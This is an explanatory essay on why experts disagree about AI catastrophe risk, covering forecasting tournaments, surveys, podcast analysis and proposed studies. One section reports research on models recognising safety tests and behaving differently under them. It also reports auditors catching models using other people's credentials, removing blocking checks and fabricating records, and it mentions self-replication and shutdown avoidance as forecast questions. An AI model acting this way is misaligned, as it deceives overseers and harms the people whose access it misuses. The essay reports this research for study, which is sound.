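Forecasts can also come true because people believe them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of rapid AI progress may similarly attract the investment that produces it. A warning tends to have the opposite effect, by prompting people to prevent what it predicts.

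Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing the defences directly. They can send decoy orders to companies that make DNA and count how many get through, or compare companies that adopted a safeguard with similar ones that did not.

### Models that recognise a test can spoil it

Solutionists rely heavily on tests of how models behave. These tests lose most of their value if badly aligned models can recognise them. Suppose an audit passes 95 percent of well-aligned models and 20 percent of badly aligned ones, so a well-aligned model is 4.75 times as likely to pass. If half of the badly aligned models recognise the audit and behave well during it, 60 percent of them will pass, and the ratio drops to about 1.6.

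Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises a December post in which OpenAI said that each generation of its models detects tests more easily, so a test that seemed real to one generation may not seem real to the next. Models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

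Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real use. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae. This is the reverse of the worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

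The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that the test measured whether they heeded warnings succeeded 61 percent of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material succeeded 23 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and could match the test to real use only roughly. But if the error can go either way, testers can't correct it by lowering every score a little.

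One recent model did behave better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in its predecessor. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, Gray Swan's low figure for the same model may be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

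RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains that OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for bad behaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These findings show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Monitoring real use gives a better idea of frequency, but only for tasks that customers already give the model, and those tasks seldom include a chance to seize power.

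### Decisive evidence may come too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected when harm arrives. A United Nations scientific panel identified the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

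The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, which is quick for a study of this kind. The analysis of the transcripts came nine months after publication. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, people may be able to download a model as capable as a closed one before a trial like this shows how dangerous the closed model is.

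Governments can avoid months of argument after evidence appears by deciding in advance how they will respond to it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing policy if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Observing and adjusting works only if the warning sign comes before the danger and people outside the company can see it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research are internal company records. If a laboratory's progress sped up before it released anything, outsiders might be the last to learn of it. They also acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines there may be no time to observe and adjust, so governments would have to prepare for several futures at once.

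### What evidence cannot settle

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to limit AI, because they weigh the possible harms differently. Suppose the quiet year has left someone only 13 percent confident in the curtailment claims. If wrongly limiting AI does one unit of harm and wrongly allowing it does *L* units, he should prefer the limit when 0.13 × *L* is greater than 0.87, or when *L* is above about 6.7. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than a delay will want the limit even at far lower confidence, while someone who gives most weight to the cures that people now alive would miss may not want it at 13 percent.

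They may also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Drug companies generally have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while most software companies can sell a program until somebody shows that it does harm. The scientists who signed the October letter want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, which puts the burden on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor put more of it on those who want restrictions.

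Whether a government demands proof of danger or proof of safety matters more when the evidence is weak. Hong and colleagues did not show that AI helps novices complete the main laboratory tasks, so a government that demands proof of danger has no reason to act on their trial. But their interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That does not rule out a doubling, so the trial would not justify relaxing if the government demands proof of safety. A larger trial with newer models would narrow the interval, but people would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

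## Attempts to find out why the sides disagree

Researchers need to know what the sides disagree about before they can collect evidence that would distinguish between the stances. To find out, some have had opponents work together for weeks, and others have surveyed experts or analyzed recorded arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments, so the Institute ran another study in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time.

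*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

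The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where one person from each side had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

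| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
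| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, when the sceptics listed the concerned side's best points, they left out its argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time. The two arguments start from opposite assumptions about what happens by default, so a person who hears only one of them will find it hard to see why anyone disagrees.

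### The best crux and how little it closed

The organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning factual questions whose answers would change somebody's conclusion. They turned the most promising into 33 forecasts that took about ten minutes each and four longer ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

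The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to narrow their disagreement more than any other.

The pair in the middle of the ranking shows how small the effect was. Under the aliases Blake and Yael, they put the risk at 0.2 and 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to about 19. Together they gave a positive finding about a 22 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap by 1.2 points on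 average, or about 5 percent.

Nearly all of that comes from the case in which METR does not find the abilities and the concerned side becomes less worried. The median sceptic would raise his estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR found them, but he gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts, because the question requires all three abilities together.

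The disappointing result follows partly from how probabilities work. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will ever raise that estimate above 1 percent. Any method that weights a crux by how likely it is will therefore find few good cruxes for confident sceptics, even if the right evidence would change their minds at once.

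The widest gap between the groups' medians on any question was over whether the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The concerned group gave this an 80 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 10 percent, yet learning the answer would not change either median participant's estimate of the risk. The same was true of their disagreement over whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year.

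Each group would learn most from seeing its own kind of expert change position. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would raise their risk estimates, and the concerned group's was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve theirs. Answering the second question would be expected to push the sides further apart. One concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30 percent, and a sceptic, Claire, put it at one in a billion. Riley would drop to 15 percent if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34 percent if they did not. Combining the two participants' forecasts gives only about a 5 percent chance that the researchers will do so. Since Claire's estimate would stay the same, the expected gap grows from 30 to roughly 33 points.

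Two of the quick questions concern the remedies that solutionists and advocates of curtailment hope for:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to sceptics | Chance, according to concerned | Concerned estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause on AI research of at least six months | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept | 5% | 5% | 2% |

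The sceptics would hardly change their estimates in either case. The concerned group's drop from 25 to 9 percent probably overstates what a pause itself would achieve, because most participants seem to have based their answers on what the event would reveal about the world. Governments that agreed to stop AI research for six months would also be taking the danger seriously in other ways.

### Agreement over a thousand years

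The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years differed by only ten points. They disagreed mainly about timing. By this measure, many of the sceptics hold the second of the four positions called quietism, that takeover may happen but is far off. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity as for a 25 percent chance.

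Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to differing expectations about how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

Different starting points lie behind these disagreements. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested this was because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who predicts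 continuity can point to the record. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

### The 2026 panel

The Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. To count as AGI, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

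A difference of three years is tiny compared with the 405 years between the two groups in 2023, though the questions are not the same. It also reverses the pattern of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

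In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This weakens the case of quietists who expect progress to stall. It matters much less for quietists who already thought AI would surpass people at most cognitive work this century and doubt only that catastrophe would follow.

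### A survey of AI experts

A common complaint about sceptics is that they have not read the literature. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the experts were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements.

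The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

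The clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent said those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Their position resembles the responsible scepticism that Williams describes, and sorting everybody in a study into two camps would hide it.

The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Fifteen percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

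Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible seldom study it.

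Field's study included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were not enough to establish that the reading had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance seems to explain little of the disagreement among people who are willing to read.

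The sample also limits what anyone can conclude. Field contacted 1,090 people, and only about a tenth replied. The published averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

### Taking podcast arguments apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied opponents without bringing them together. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's opinions about AI into chains of premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated, and 76 percent of the conclusions depended on at least one of these.

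On existential risk, the method found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models judged the two conclusions contradictory in 82 percent of the pairs. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
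|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers' root disagreements are mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts, although speakers mention current facts more than anything else. For example, the researchers compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree at root about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies when there may be no second chance. Four further disagreements between them depend on whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually.

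An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* sorted premises into four types, with no category for forecasts. The difference between forecasts and facts matters because a government can commission research into a disputed fact, but a forecast may stay in dispute until the outcome is known.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196. Their check covered extraction, but errors in the later step, when the models decided what two speakers disagreed about, would be harder to catch. The podcast's guests are also not a sample of experts, and people may argue differently in public than they reason in private.

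The low share of value judgements may also understate how much people's values differ. Nearly everybody who discusses extinction on a podcast opposes it, and the differences appear once people discuss what to do. For example, people with the same forecast of the danger can want pauses of very different lengths because they give future generations different weight.

### Common ground on paper

*AI 2027* (April 2025) and *AI as Normal Technology* are widely read and opposed accounts of AI's future. The first is a scenario in which AI companies automate AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows, while the second expects decades of gradual change. The two sides later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI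 would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade.

That makes much of the dispute a disagreement about a forecast, which fits the podcast study's findings. The authors could also support some of the same policies without agreeing on the forecast, including more transparency, more auditing, and more government capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. Each side gives up little by supporting these policies, since none of them limits how capable a system may become or who may publish one.

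### Facts, the long run and institutions

Near-term facts explain the least of the disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, people disagreed by 70 percentage points about a regulation but drew no conclusion from it, and in the podcast study, current facts were the most underrepresented source of conflict. Long-run expectations explain much more, especially those about how quickly AI will surpass people and whether failures will be recoverable.

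Trust in institutions is harder to judge, because nobody has measured it directly. It was one of the four expectations that divided the groups in 2023, and half of the concerned participants who became calmer credited the reaction of governments and the public. One sceptic thought humans had "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the other side believed. Yet no concerned participant named policy responses as the main disagreement. In the podcasts, eleven of the pessimistic chains relied on technology outpacing human oversight, which is partly a claim about institutions. Field's closest statement, about turning off a misbehaving AI, doesn't distinguish doubts about the machine from doubts about its owners.

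### What the studies asked about proliferation

None of the 37 forecasting questions in the adversarial collaboration has a label that refers to open-weight models, theft of weights or how many groups hold powerful models. The closest question was whether the computation needed for the best performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month by 2030. Such a fall would let far more groups train powerful models, but participants treated it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The question was one of the two that the organisers singled out as bringing the sides closer together.

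None of Field's nine statements mentions spread, but the subject came up in the podcasts, which had no set questions. LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry and so keep any one actor from gaining a lasting, decisive advantage. An advocate of curtailment could accept his forecast and draw the opposite conclusion. The two would then disagree about what rapid spread causes, and further measurements of the open-weight lag would not settle that.

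Safety experts also disagree about the spread of AI. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, had no standard question about open models, but the respondents differed over whether the main risk came from large companies' private models or from open ones. Four emphasised recklessness by the companies, while one was more worried about misuse of open-source models. All the respondents took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so agreeing about the danger did not settle who should be allowed to have the technology.

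### What a better study would ask

The 2023 study compared sceptics with everyone who was worried, so it put solutionists and advocates of curtailment in the same group. Those two disagree about remedies, and a question about total risk cannot tell them apart. A better study would recruit people from all three stances.

It would also cover how the risk depends on the number of groups that hold the strongest systems. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. The first thinks it is 5 percent if four companies hold these systems and 35 percent if 200 groups do, and considers the two outcomes equally likely. The second thinks it is 20 percent either way. They would give the same answer to the main question of 2023, but only the first has a reason to support limiting the number of holders.

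The four questions about spread could then become forecasts with dates:

| Question | A forecast that would test it |
|---|---|
| How fast does a capability spread? | By the end of April 2027, will an open-weight model take control of the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra beat? |
| Can anyone stop it? | If the United States and China banned the publication of such models, could the public still download one two years later? |
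| How harmful is each new holder? | In a repeat of the 2025 biology trial with current models, will AI at least double the share of novices who finish the main tasks? |
| Do defenders keep up? | By the end of 2027, will most hospitals in a named country install critical security fixes within a week? |

Participants should forecast combinations of events as well as single events, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for combinations. The danger from spread depends on several things being true at once, so each may look unimportant alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short open-weight lag has a 50 percent chance and large uplift to novices has an independent 20 percent chance. If catastrophe is 50 percent likely when both are true and 5 percent likely otherwise, the starting risk is 9.5 percent. Learning only that the lag is short raises the risk to 14 percent, while learning that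 both are true raises it to 50 percent.

Before the forecasting begins, the organisers should choose judges whom every group accepts. In 2023 a panel chosen by the concerned side was to decide whether anyone had solved alignment, and the sceptics would have ignored its verdict. Counting stolen model weights or failed security tests would depend less on trusting anyone's opinion.

Finally, each forecast about a policy needs two versions. Participants should say how likely a catastrophe would be if they learned that governments had banned the publication of powerful models, and how likely it would be if a ban came about for reasons unrelated to the danger. Only the second answer isolates the ban's effect, because the first also reflects what the ban would reveal about the state of the world.
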